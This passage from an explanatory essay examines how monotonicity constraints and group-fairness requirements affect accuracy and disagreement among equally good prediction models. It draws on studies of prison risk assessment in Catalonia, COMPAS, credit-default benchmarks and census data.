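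For 78 models that are wrong 35.4% of the time, the lower bound on agreement is about 0.54. The Catalan models' observed agreement of 0.91 is far higher, so they must make most of their mistakes about the same people. A developer can calculate the bound before training any rival models, because the best model's error and the tolerance together determine the highest error rate a rival can have. But the bound doesn't explain why the mistakes of a particular set of models coincide.

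### The lowest-risk policy

The lowest-risk policy resolves the remaining disagreements in the prisoner's favour. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi, with the points systems from the first stage, and with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
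|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost (average) | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| First-stage points systems (average) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The policy's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody in the test set would reoffend is right 71% of the time. RisCanvi predicts that almost nobody will reoffend, so it is slightly more accurate than the policy even though it misses most reoffenders. On balanced accuracy, the policy is about level with CatBoost and the first-stage points systems.

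The policy mainly trades one kind of error for another. Compared with the average first-stage points system, it wrongly flags about 200 fewer people but misses about 77 more reoffenders. Someone who thinks missing a reoffender is more than about two and a half times as bad as wrongly flagging a prisoner should reject that trade.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for models, because finding more of them can raise the number of reoffenders missed but never lower it.

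### Did the constraints cause the agreement?

Earlier studies, including those on COMPAS, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that this may be partly because their own models had to satisfy the monotonicity constraints and have similar error rates across groups. Their caution is warranted, because they had no set of unconstrained models for comparison. CatBoost also obeyed the monotonicity constraints, and RisCanvi is a single model. The Catalan study also differs from the COMPAS studies in its population, features, measures and search method, and any of these could explain the higher agreement. Even if the extra requirements did cause it, the effect might come from the fairness search rather than the monotonicity constraints.

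The search was also incomplete. None of the runs reached a proven optimum, and each measured its tolerance from its own starting model, which may not have been close to the best in the class. The true share of people with disputed predictions could therefore be well above 30%. Marx and colleagues found on COMPAS that a systematic search can reveal far more disputes than ordinary training does. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the problem and leave to future work whether some model that meets their requirements could reverse a given prisoner's prediction.

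There is still a plausible way for non-negative weights to produce this pattern of different weights and similar predictions. Risk factors often occur together. Suppose that every pair of features has a correlation of at least ρ, with ρ above zero. Then the scores of any two points systems without negative weights also have a correlation of at least ρ. (With every feature scaled to have a variance of 1, the covariance of the scores is at least ρ times the product of the two systems' total weights, and neither score's standard deviation can exceed its total weight.)

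A system that counts only drug dependence and one that counts only criminal friendships would still flag many of the same people. If negative weights were allowed, a system could score people by the difference between the two features, which is uncorrelated with their sum when both features have equal variance. How much this matters in Catalonia depends on how strongly the 43 features correlate and on whether accurate models would use many negative weights if allowed.

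### Do simpler classes agree more?

Other studies compare model classes that differ in flexibility. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for COMPAS: multiplicity affects 44% of people with linear models and 69.4% with decision trees. These figures come from studies that measured different things, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for simpler classes than it appears.

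The 44% is the ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found for linear classifiers at a tolerance of one percentage point. Meyer and colleagues attribute the 69.4% to Cooper and colleagues, who measured self-consistency instead and set no tolerance. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of switching from linear models to trees.

Cooper and colleagues compare several model classes using the same procedure on the same data. The table shows the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75, meaning that at least 15 of 101 models gave a different prediction from the rest. The figures are approximate because the paper reports them separately for two demographic groups.

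| Data set | Model class | Average error | People with self-consistency below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 33% | 23% |
| COMPAS | random forest | 37% | 54% |
| COMPAS | single decision tree | 39% | 63% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | logistic regression | 19% | 2% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | random forest | 22% | 26% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | single decision tree | 28% | 58% |
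| Income, California | logistic regression | 22% | 1% |
| Income, California | random forest | 22% | 33% |
| Income, California | single decision tree | 25% | 50% |

Logistic regression was the most consistent model class on all three data sets. It was also the most accurate on COMPAS and the Taiwanese data, so its lower error could explain some of the difference in consistency there. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference on the Californian data, where random forests were about as accurate as logistic regression but gave inconsistent predictions for a third of people, compared with 1% for logistic regression.

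However, these figures measure how stable a training procedure is when the data change. Logistic regression tends to produce nearly the same model each time, even when other linear models would be just as accurate. One of those other models might still accept an applicant whom the trained model refused.

Flexibility also can't be the whole explanation. When Cooper and colleagues replaced each COMPAS tree with a majority vote of 51 trees, the share of people with consistency below 0.75 fell from about 63% to about 13%. Majority votes form a larger model class than single trees, since 51 copies of one tree vote exactly as that tree does. The votes were more consistent because voting averages out random differences between training samples, and this used no knowledge of the social setting.

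Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) provide a better comparison with linear models in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that ends in a default prediction. They enumerated every list with at most two rules before the default, using a fixed vocabulary of 64 conditions. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 29% and discrepancy was 11%, compared with the 44% and 17% that Marx and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Both teams searched for all the good models rather than sampling a few, so this is reasonable evidence that a small class can leave fewer people with conflicting predictions. But the teams prepared the records differently, which may explain some of the gap.

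Data preparation can substantially affect how much models disagree. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, trained tree-based models on 21 data sets in which one outcome was rarer than the other. They tried ten ways of balancing the outcomes, such as duplicating records of the rarer one, and all ten produced more disagreement than the original data. Marx and colleagues also duplicated records of the rarer outcome but report a negligible effect on their measures. Mata and colleagues kept the original proportions.

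Cavus and Biecek also tried removing features that had no statistically significant relationship with the outcome. On its own, this made no significant difference to disagreement. The result is a reason to doubt that models with fewer features will agree more, although removing features this way isn't a contextual restriction, because the choice of features depends on the sample.

### Does the number of parameters matter?

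Lockfisch and colleagues found that larger medical-imaging networks agreed more when they were also more accurate, and suggest that the number of adjustable weights may matter little for disagreement in practice. Their reasoning applies to networks that already have more weights than training images.

Their main experiments, on four network designs, show how much disagreement can vary for other reasons. Among 50 copies of a network, the share of images they disagreed on ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The blood-cell networks were about 99% accurate and the ultrasound networks about 88%. The ultrasound dataset was also small, with 546 training and 156 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues treated networks as equally good if a statistical test could not separate them, and with so few test images, a network with a 17% error could count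 as equal to one with a 7% error. A tolerance of one percentage point would have excluded many of those networks.

They also cite a result that helps explain the link with accuracy. Two independently trained networks from a well-calibrated set disagree about as often as each is wrong. The Catalan points systems don't follow this pattern, since they disagreed about 9% of people while each was probably wrong about a third of people. They shared most of their errors, perhaps because the 43 features contain too little information to predict what a prisoner will do after release.

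The medical study therefore gives a good reason not to judge a restriction by how many parameters it removes. The study can't show what a contextual rule would do, because it did not impose one.

### Testing a rule on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of a contextual rule on whether models agree about individuals. The benchmark of credit-risk models compares versions with and without monotonicity constraints, but it measures the loss in predictive performance. Isolating the effect would require training the same class of model on the same records with and without the rule, then comparing how many people receive conflicting predictions.

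Testing whether a ban on negative weights makes models agree more about individuals would not require new methods. Marx and colleagues designed their integer programs so that a developer can add constraints on a model's form, and this ban is one of the simplest. Researchers could use these programs to search for rival models twice, once with the ban and once without it.

The experiment would be easier still with rule lists, because the enumeration by Mata and colleagues already contains every candidate. Researchers could delete the lists that violate a constraint and recalculate ambiguity for the rest. Requiring that a longer criminal record never lower the predicted risk would remove both lists that the paper prints as an example of disagreement. One predicts that a 19-year-old woman will reoffend if she has no prior offences, but not if she has one. The other predicts reoffending for some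 people with more than three prior offences, but not if they also have a juvenile misdemeanour. The two lists have accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9% and disagree about 32.5% of people. If both were deleted, the remaining lists might still disagree about many of the same people.

In Catalonia, researchers would need four sets of models, one with the monotonicity constraints, one with the fairness search, one with both, and one with neither. Each set would need equal computing time. They should judge all four sets by the same fixed error limit, and also by a tolerance relative to the best model in each class. They should also repeat the training on resampled data to see whether the constraints make it more stable.

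Almost any restriction might reduce disagreement if it removes enough models. To test whether the content of the monotonicity constraints matters, researchers could compare them with a technical limit, such as a cap on the number of features, that reduces accuracy by the same amount. If the models agreed about just as many prisoners under the cap, the knowledge about prisons behind the constraints would have added nothing to agreement. The case for the constraints would then depend on the reason for excluding a model, for example that it penalises prisoners for making progress.

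## What restrictions cost in accuracy

An income rule can make a bank's model less accurate by excluding the best model in the class, or more accurate by keeping the model from fitting chance patterns in the records. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rule is true and how much data the bank has.

### Two errors that move in opposite directions

In terms of Sterkenburg's distinction between approximation error (the error of the best model in the class) and estimation error (the trained model's additional error), the cost of a restriction is

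price = rise in approximation error − fall in estimation error.

If the best model already satisfies the rule, the restriction leaves approximation error unchanged and usually improves accuracy a little. Otherwise, it raises approximation error by a fixed amount that more data cannot reduce. The reduction in estimation error shrinks as the bank collects more records, so the net loss of accuracy from a false rule grows with the amount of data.

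Suppose 72% of married customers and 68% of single customers repay, and a bank has equal numbers of both. The bank estimates each group's chance of repayment from past records. If it is not allowed to use marital status, it has to give everyone the same estimate. The best shared estimate is 70%, which is two percentage points off for everybody and adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the mean squared error. The table shows how much error each method adds, on average, compared with knowing the true rates.

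| Past records per group | Separate estimates | One shared estimate | Price of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.0025 | −0.0017 |
| 262 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

With few records, the bank predicts better using one shared estimate for both groups, even though their repayment rates differ, because separate estimates are unreliable. If both groups had a true repayment rate of 70%, the shared estimate would be better at every sample size, but its advantage would shrink as the number of records grew.

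A monotonicity constraint in the wrong direction eventually reduces accuracy by the same amount here. If single customers may never score below married ones, the bank's most accurate option is to score both groups equally.

### The price of monotonicity in five credit data sets

The most direct measurements come from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a benchmark published in December 2025 by independent researcher Petr Koklev. Koklev trained models to predict default or bankruptcy on five public data sets, using the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, with and without monotonicity constraints. Both versions used the same features and the same training and test records, and their settings were chosen from the same options, so any difference in performance should come from the constraints.

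Koklev chose the constraints using economic reasoning and earlier research on credit risk, checked their directions against the training data, and left features with ambiguous evidence unconstrained. On Lending Club, a dataset of peer-to-peer loans, predicted risk could not rise with income or credit score, or fall as the debt-to-income ratio rose. Because of the check against the training data, these accuracy losses apply to rules that broadly agree with the data. A normative rule that contradicts the data would probably reduce accuracy more.

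Some of the constraints are still questionable. On the Taiwanese credit card data, one prevents single customers from having a lower predicted risk than otherwise identical married ones, because single people default more often on average. A bank could hardly justify refusing someone credit for being single. Another constraint prevents predicted risk from falling as the credit limit rises. But banks tend to give higher limits to customers they already trust, so the true relationship may be the opposite, and this constraint may account for part of the loss of accuracy on this data set.

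The main measure is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The *price of monotonicity* is the percentage lost when the constraints are added:

price in AUC = 100% × (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

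The benchmark also uses the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, so the decline in performance is measured as the percentage by which the score rises. The table gives averages over the three libraries.

| Data set | Training records | Constrained features | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
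| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

Across the 15 combinations of data set and library, the loss in AUC ranged from −0.5% (a slight gain) to 2.9%. In ten of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The intervals come from resampling the test records, so they don't include variation from using a different training sample.

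Suppose the unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.80. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it ranks 800 correctly. The largest relative reduction in AUC, 2.9%, lowers this to about 777. Guessing would get 500 right, so the constraints remove 23 of the 300 correct rankings that the model adds over guessing, or nearly 8%. With the average reduction on the Lending Club data, the model ranks about one fewer pair in 1,000 correctly.

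Most of these losses look small compared with the drop in accuracy of up to about 15% that Sokol and colleagues found when they granted every applicant's complaint. The comparison is rough because accuracy and AUC measure different things and only German Credit appears in both studies.

Koklev suggests that constraints substantially reduce accuracy when there are many of them relative to the number of records. But scarce data are normally a reason to restrict a model more, because estimation error is largest when there are few records. German Credit has by far the fewest records and loses little accuracy, although its 300 test records make that estimate very uncertain. Nearly the same share of features is constrained in Give Me Some Credit as in Polish Bankruptcy, but the loss in accuracy is less than a tenth as large.

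A more likely explanation is that some of the 41 Polish rules exclude real patterns. Under one rule, higher sales relative to inventory never raise the risk of bankruptcy, but a firm may have little inventory because its suppliers have stopped giving it credit. The rules also cover both the ratio of debts to assets and its inverse. Neither ratio can change while the other stays fixed, so it is hard to tell which economic claim causes the loss of accuracy.

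### A low price does not prove a rule true

A rule can also be cheap because the model hardly needs the feature. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves a limit on the price that makes this precise. A model that ignores income satisfies the rule that a higher income never lowers the score. It also satisfies the opposite rule, because its score doesn't change with income at all. The best model under either rule is therefore at least as good as the best model without the feature, which gives

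0 ≤ price of the rule ≤ loss from dropping the constrained features.

If other features can stand in for income, dropping it barely reduces accuracy, and even a false rule about it will appear to reduce accuracy only slightly. Kriuk showed this with 26,681 wildfire records by constraining how four weather measures affect predicted severity. The constraints lowered the model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.047 when the model also had the fire's coordinates, and by 0.347 when it didn't. A bank that constrains how its model uses income but also lets it use postcode and job title could similarly underestimate the importance of its rule.

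Koklev ran a test, using only XGBoost, that helps rule out this explanation. The test reversed every constraint, so that, for example, a higher income could never lower the predicted risk of default.

| Data set | Price in AUC, intended directions | Price in AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
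| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 4% |

By Kriuk's theorem, the reversed constraints can't reduce accuracy more than dropping the features would. Dropping them would therefore lower AUC by at least about 10% on Lending Club and 21% on Give Me Some Credit, although the theorem concerns the best models in each class, which training only approximates. The features clearly matter on both datasets, and the intended constraints preserve nearly all of their contribution to accuracy. Lending Club also has more than 800,000 training records, so constraints can do little to reduce estimation error there, and a seriously false set of rules should have noticeably lowered accuracy.

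The Polish result is much less reassuring, because the intended constraints reduced accuracy more than half as much as the reversed ones did. This suggests that many of the constraint directions are doubtful or that the unconstrained features carry much of the same information. Because the test reversed all the constraints at once, it can't identify a single bad constraint among several good ones.

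### Good rankings with worse probabilities

On the Polish Bankruptcy dataset, AUC fell by only 2.4% while the Brier score worsened by 12.9%. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose three equally large groups of borrowers have default rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. One model predicts exactly these rates, and another predicts 20%, 30% and 40%. Both put the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUC, but the second model's Brier score is about 12% worse.

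A bank that lends to the safest two-thirds of applicants would make the same decisions with either model. A bank that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is at least 50% would refuse the last group under the first model and nobody under the second. With a threshold of 25%, it would refuse the last group under both models and the middle group only under the second. People near a fixed threshold can therefore get a different decision even when the ranking hasn't changed, and a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would charge many others the wrong rate.

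The bank can often repair such errors by using fresh records to fit a function that never decreases, then rescaling the scores with it. This keeps the applicants in the same order and doesn't break the monotonicity constraints.

Rescaling would probably not recover the whole loss in the Polish case, however, because the ranking of the riskiest firms also got worse. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how many of the firms flagged as risky really go bankrupt, fell by 14% to 16%, depending on the library.

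AUC can be insensitive to such a change when failures are rare, and only 4.7% of the Polish firms went bankrupt. For example, a model that ranks 150 failing firms as riskier than 3,000 surviving ones has an AUC of 1. If 60 of the survivors move to the top of the list, AUC falls only to 0.98, because each failing firm still ranks above the other 2,940 survivors. But a lender that wants to catch all 150 failures must now refuse 210 firms, including 60 that would survive.

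None of these measures shows how many applicants would get a different decision under the constraints, or whether two constrained models agree more often than two unconstrained ones. The loss in accuracy is a poor guide to either question, because a restriction can change a model's behaviour in many cases with little effect on accuracy. In Kriuk's wildfire data, the unconstrained model broke the textbook rules in about 48% of the cases where a small change in the weather noticeably moved its score, yet enforcing those rules lowered accuracy by only 0.047.

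### Why accurate restricted models are often available

There is a general argument that restrictions should reduce accuracy only slightly in fields such as lending and criminal justice, where outcomes are noisy. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that problems with noisy outcomes tend to have large Rashomon sets, and that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model, or one that satisfies an extra requirement such as monotonicity.

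Their main example is a loan-default data set from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, had average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and accuracy varied by about two points between test samples. The most accurate was an interpretable model that combines several small scorecards. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

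*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes training error a less reliable guide to error on new cases, so flexible models overfit. An analyst who notices this on held-out data will move to a simpler class. When the researchers flipped labels at random in four data sets, the usual method of choosing a tree's depth selected shallower trees.

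A simpler class also tends to have a higher *Rashomon ratio*, the share of its models that are nearly as good as its best. Across 19 data sets, this ratio fell as Semenova and colleagues allowed deeper trees or linear models with more features, because the added complexity created bad models faster than good ones.

Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set of the complex class has room for ten separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, so at least ten simple models are good. A larger set has room for more balls.

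This works well for shallow trees, which can approximate deeper ones, but less well for contextual rules such as monotonicity constraints. If a model badly violates such a constraint, no monotone model closely approximates it. In the earlier example where the low- and high-income groups repaid more often than the middle-income group, every model that obeyed the income rule disagreed with the best model on at least a third of the customers.

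Rudin and colleagues suggest listing the whole Rashomon set and searching it for models that satisfy the rule, which current algorithms can do for small trees and some other simple classes. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes proving in advance that such a model exists as challenging in general. The proof is easy in one case. If some good model ignores income, Kriuk's argument implies that the Rashomon set already contains a model that obeys the income rule.

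Lenders noticed that many different models could predict equally well long before anyone explained why. Rudin recounts that Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, replying to Breiman's 2001 paper, reported that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data. He also reported that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm for noisy problems. Singh and Castillo also describe reoffending as a noisy outcome with many equally accurate models. However, both their points systems and the CatBoost models they compared them with were monotone, so the similar results don't show how monotonicity affects accuracy.

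### Where simpler models fall behind

Rudin states two conditions for the argument to hold. The outcome must be noisy, and the simple class must be able to approximate the complex one. Recognising a chair in a photograph fails the first condition because the image determines the right answer, and very large networks perform best on such tasks. Plain linear models often fail the second. For example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent.

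In recent results on tabular data, simple models sometimes score far below more flexible ones. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network and compares it with standard methods on seven data sets, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every outcome equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost on five data sets and trailed it by about 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. On the data set with the largest gap, the interpretable network scored 0.634 and XGBoost 0.638, so the gap there came from the choice of simple model class rather than from interpretability.

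It is also hard to predict which simple class will work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested seven interpretable classification methods on 79 data sets and found no stable ranking. Properties such as the number of records or how nearly linear the data were did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A bank therefore has to measure on its own records how much accuracy it would lose by limiting itself to additive models or small trees.

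### The abundance that makes a rule cheap

When the Rashomon set is large, at least one good model is likely to satisfy the bank's rule, so the rule reduces accuracy only slightly. But a large set can also contain many models that satisfy the rule and still disagree about the same applicant, which is the multiplicity the rule is supposed to reduce.

Semenova and colleagues provide evidence that noise increases both. They define *pattern diversity* as the average share of people on whom two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ, counting each distinct set of predictions once. If the best model has an error of L and the tolerance is ε, they prove that

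pattern diversity ≤ 2(L + ε)(1 − L − ε) + 2ε.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is about 22% when the best model misclassifies 10% of people. It rises to about 47% when the best model misclassifies 33%, which is roughly the error rate of the best linear model on COMPAS.

This is only an upper limit, and the researchers have no matching lower limit, so the evidence that actual disagreement rises with noise comes mainly from experiments. In these, they randomly flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets and listed all the good decision trees of depth 4 each time. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Pattern diversity also rose on most of the data sets but stayed about level on two, including FICO, which was probably very noisy to begin with.

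A bank in a noisy field can therefore expect its first few well-founded rules to reduce accuracy only slightly, but a small loss doesn't show that the rules have resolved many of the conflicting predictions between models. The bank could keep adding rules as long as good models remain, but a long list can reduce accuracy considerably, as the 41 constraints did on the Polish data.

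## Group fairness requirements as restrictions on the model class

A group fairness requirement limits a developer's choice of model based on how each model treats different groups, such as women and men. For example, equal error rates require a model to be wrong about the same share of each group. Like the income rule, this requirement can exclude a model for a reason other than accuracy. But it applies to each group as a whole, so it doesn't determine which members of a group the model may be wrong about.

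Requiring equal error rates may do little to reduce disagreement between models. Suppose that, of the ten loan applicants in the opening example, persons 2 to 6 are women and the other five are men. Models A, B and C are each wrong about one woman and one man, so all three meet the requirement, with an error rate of 20% in both groups. They still disagree about the same five people. Two models that are as accurate as the bank's and also meet the requirement would approve person 4.

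### Fair to groups, inconsistent about individuals

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, proved a general version of this point. For any set of records, they construct m models that each have an error of ε and equal error rates in every group, but together dispute as many people as possible:

ambiguity = the smaller of 100% and m × ε.

The proof divides each group into blocks containing a share ε of its members, and makes each model wrong about a different block. Ten models, each with an error of 10%, can therefore give every person conflicting predictions. The proof doesn't restrict the model class, so a class that a bank would use may not contain such models. It shows only that accuracy and equal error rates don't limit ambiguity by themselves.

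Long and colleagues also tested existing methods for reducing differences between groups. They trained ten versions of a classifier with different random seeds and applied each method to all ten. To measure unfairness, they took the gap between groups in how often people with good outcomes get a favourable prediction, and averaged it with the same gap for people with bad outcomes. On Brazilian exam data, the methods reduced this measure from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods made scores less consistent across the ten versions for about half of the students. On data about US high-school students, after one method was applied, the versions gave consistent predictions for roughly half of the students and split almost evenly for 20%.

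A developer who checked only accuracy and group gaps would have missed this increase in inconsistency. The size of the effect depends on the method, since a third method produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. Part of the increase may also come from how inconsistency was measured, because one of the two methods that made scores less consistent outputs yes-or-no decisions, which exaggerate small differences near the threshold.

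The remedy that Long and colleagues proposed is to average the scores of m adjusted models. If two developers each do this with their own m models, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by at least ν is at most

4 × exp(−ν²m / 2).

For a difference of 0.1, the bound falls below 5% only with nearly 900 models. In the experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US data was enough to match the consistency of single unadjusted models. This comparison favors the averages, though, because averaging unadjusted models would presumably make them more consistent too.

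Averaging can also break a fairness requirement about yes-or-no decisions, even if every model meets it, because averaging can move people across the threshold. Long and colleagues found that group gaps stayed small in their experiments, but they could not guarantee this. A requirement that women and men have the same average score still holds after averaging if every model meets it.

### Why a further requirement can increase disagreement

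Under a fixed cutoff, a fairness requirement can only remove models, so it can't create disagreement about anyone the models previously agreed on. The examples where a requirement does create new disagreement rely on a relative cutoff. In one from Long and colleagues, a classifier approves everyone above a threshold on a single feature, and the most accurate threshold is 0. Its unfairness is 0.15, but the requirement allows at most 0.1, so it is excluded. Two less accurate thresholds then tie for best, and they disagree about everyone whose feature value falls between them.

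A lower standard of accuracy probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement in the experiments. Long and colleagues compared models trained with and without a fairness method, and neither collection contained the other, so the proof about fixed cutoffs doesn't apply. They found about the same disagreement under a strict fairness requirement as under a lenient one, and more under both than with no fairness method. If a lower standard of accuracy were the main cause, the strict requirement should have produced more disagreement than the lenient one. This suggests that the disagreement comes mostly from the methods themselves, some of which add randomness. Exponentiated gradient reduction, for example, trains a series of classifiers and chooses among them at random for each decision.

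Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how much the set of affected people varies from run to run. They started with a model trained only for accuracy and used five methods to bring the groups' approval rates closer together, running each ten times. The table shows the share of people whose prediction changed in an average run and the share whose prediction changed in all ten.

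| Method | Adult: average run | Adult: all ten runs | COMPAS: average run | COMPAS: all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |

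Reject-option classification reverses predictions that the original model was unsure about. It has no random steps, so it changes the same people's predictions every time. Exponentiated gradient reduction changed nearly a fifth of predictions on Adult in an average run, but almost nobody's prediction changed in all ten runs. It was stable on COMPAS, so how much a method's randomness matters can depend greatly on the data set.

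Different methods also affected different people. Krco and colleagues found that, on all five data sets, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. A single unusual method can make this share low, but methods can also work in opposite ways. One may close a gap by refusing men whom the original model approved, and another by approving women whom that model refused. A bank can avoid variation between runs by choosing a method without random steps, but it still needs a reason for choosing that method.

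These results support Long and colleagues' conclusion that group fairness doesn't determine who gets which decision. But pursuing group fairness doesn't always lead to heavy disagreement between models. In the prison study in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo searched for models with similar error rates across groups and still found an average self-consistency of 91%.

### Group gaps that depend on which model is trained

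Error rates can be similar across groups even when individual predictions are very unstable and nobody has applied a fairness method. The random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained on COMPAS made unstable predictions, but their average error rates were similar for non-white people (36.9%) and white people (35.9%). On Adult, the error rate was 21.2% for men and 9.0% for women, and men's predictions were also less self-consistent.

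The gap in error rates between groups varied widely from one trained model to the next, so a developer who tries only a few models may find a large or small gap by chance. Cooper and colleagues therefore combined 101 models and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. The groups' error rates were then close to equal on nearly all the data sets they tried, even without a fairness method. They conclude that much of the earlier research overstated the unfairness of these data sets because it relied on too few models.

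Part of this result comes from leaving out difficult cases. On the Adult dataset, one of two exceptions to the general finding, the combined model made no prediction for 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. The gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points, but only among people who received a prediction. A second version, which averaged out more of the variation first, made no prediction for only 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women, and left a gap of 5.8 points. A lender would still have to decide about applicants who received no prediction.

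### Leaving out the protected attribute

Developers can also try to treat groups fairly by removing a protected attribute, such as sex or race, from the features. Researchers call this form of feature exclusion *fairness through unawareness*. Critics object that other features can reveal the attribute and that discarding information may make predictions worse for everyone. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) challenges the second objection and judges fairness by *disparate impact*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

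Their theory concerns people whose two possible outcomes are almost equally likely. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, refusing her is wrong 55% of the time and accepting her is wrong 45% of the time, so refusing her adds only 0.1 expected errors. Models can therefore disagree about many such people and remain almost equally accurate. If two models disagree about a share d of people, their disparate impacts can differ by at most d divided by the smaller group's share of the population. With two equally large groups, disagreement about 5% of people can change disparate impact by up to 10 percentage points.

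Logistic regression can widen the gap because it gives the protected attribute a single fixed weight. The model adds up weights and converts the sum to a probability, and a given weight changes that probability most near 50%. For example, a weight that raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise one of 50% to 68%. A weight that reflects a modest overall difference between groups can therefore reverse many decisions near the threshold.

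Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data, predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 from education and sex alone. The model required roughly a master's degree to predict a high income for a woman but only an associate's degree for a man. It predicted high incomes for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Removing sex as a feature changed these figures to 38.9% and 44.9%, and lowered accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%. The gap became much smaller, and women now had the higher rate because more of them had advanced degrees.

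The same pattern appeared with full sets of features. Höltgen and Oliver removed sex, race or citizenship from logistic regressions and boosted trees trained on two US census data sets and one on Swiss job seekers. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1% and sometimes rose, while disparate impact fell by about 15% to 80%. The census data sets each contain more than a million records, so scarce data is unlikely to explain the small loss of accuracy.

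Höltgen and Oliver also examined a proposed Austrian system for allocating job training. It would have denied training to people with the lowest predicted chances of finding work, a group that included 5% of women and 3% of men. The published model lowered women's scores because of their gender, and lowered them further for women with care obligations, which were recorded only for women. They approximated the system with the Swiss records. With boosted trees, 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men fell into the excluded group. Removing gender changed these shares to 6.1% and 4.5%, while AUC fell from 0.700 to 0.697.

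The Austrian system also illustrates the objection about proxies. If the employment service had deleted gender but kept care obligations, the model could still have penalised many women through that feature. Höltgen and Oliver accept that unawareness is not enough to ensure fairness, and they warn against excluding protected attributes by default, since including them may do more good than harm in some medical settings. In their experiments, the remaining features didn't fully replace the missing attribute, but this may not hold for other data. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. Deleting a column changes the procedure, but its effect on the distribution depends on what the other columns contain.

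Höltgen and Oliver compared models that used the attribute with models that didn't. They did not measure how often two unaware models disagreed about the same person, so none of this establishes that unaware models agree more about individuals.

### Fairer models that a restriction excludes

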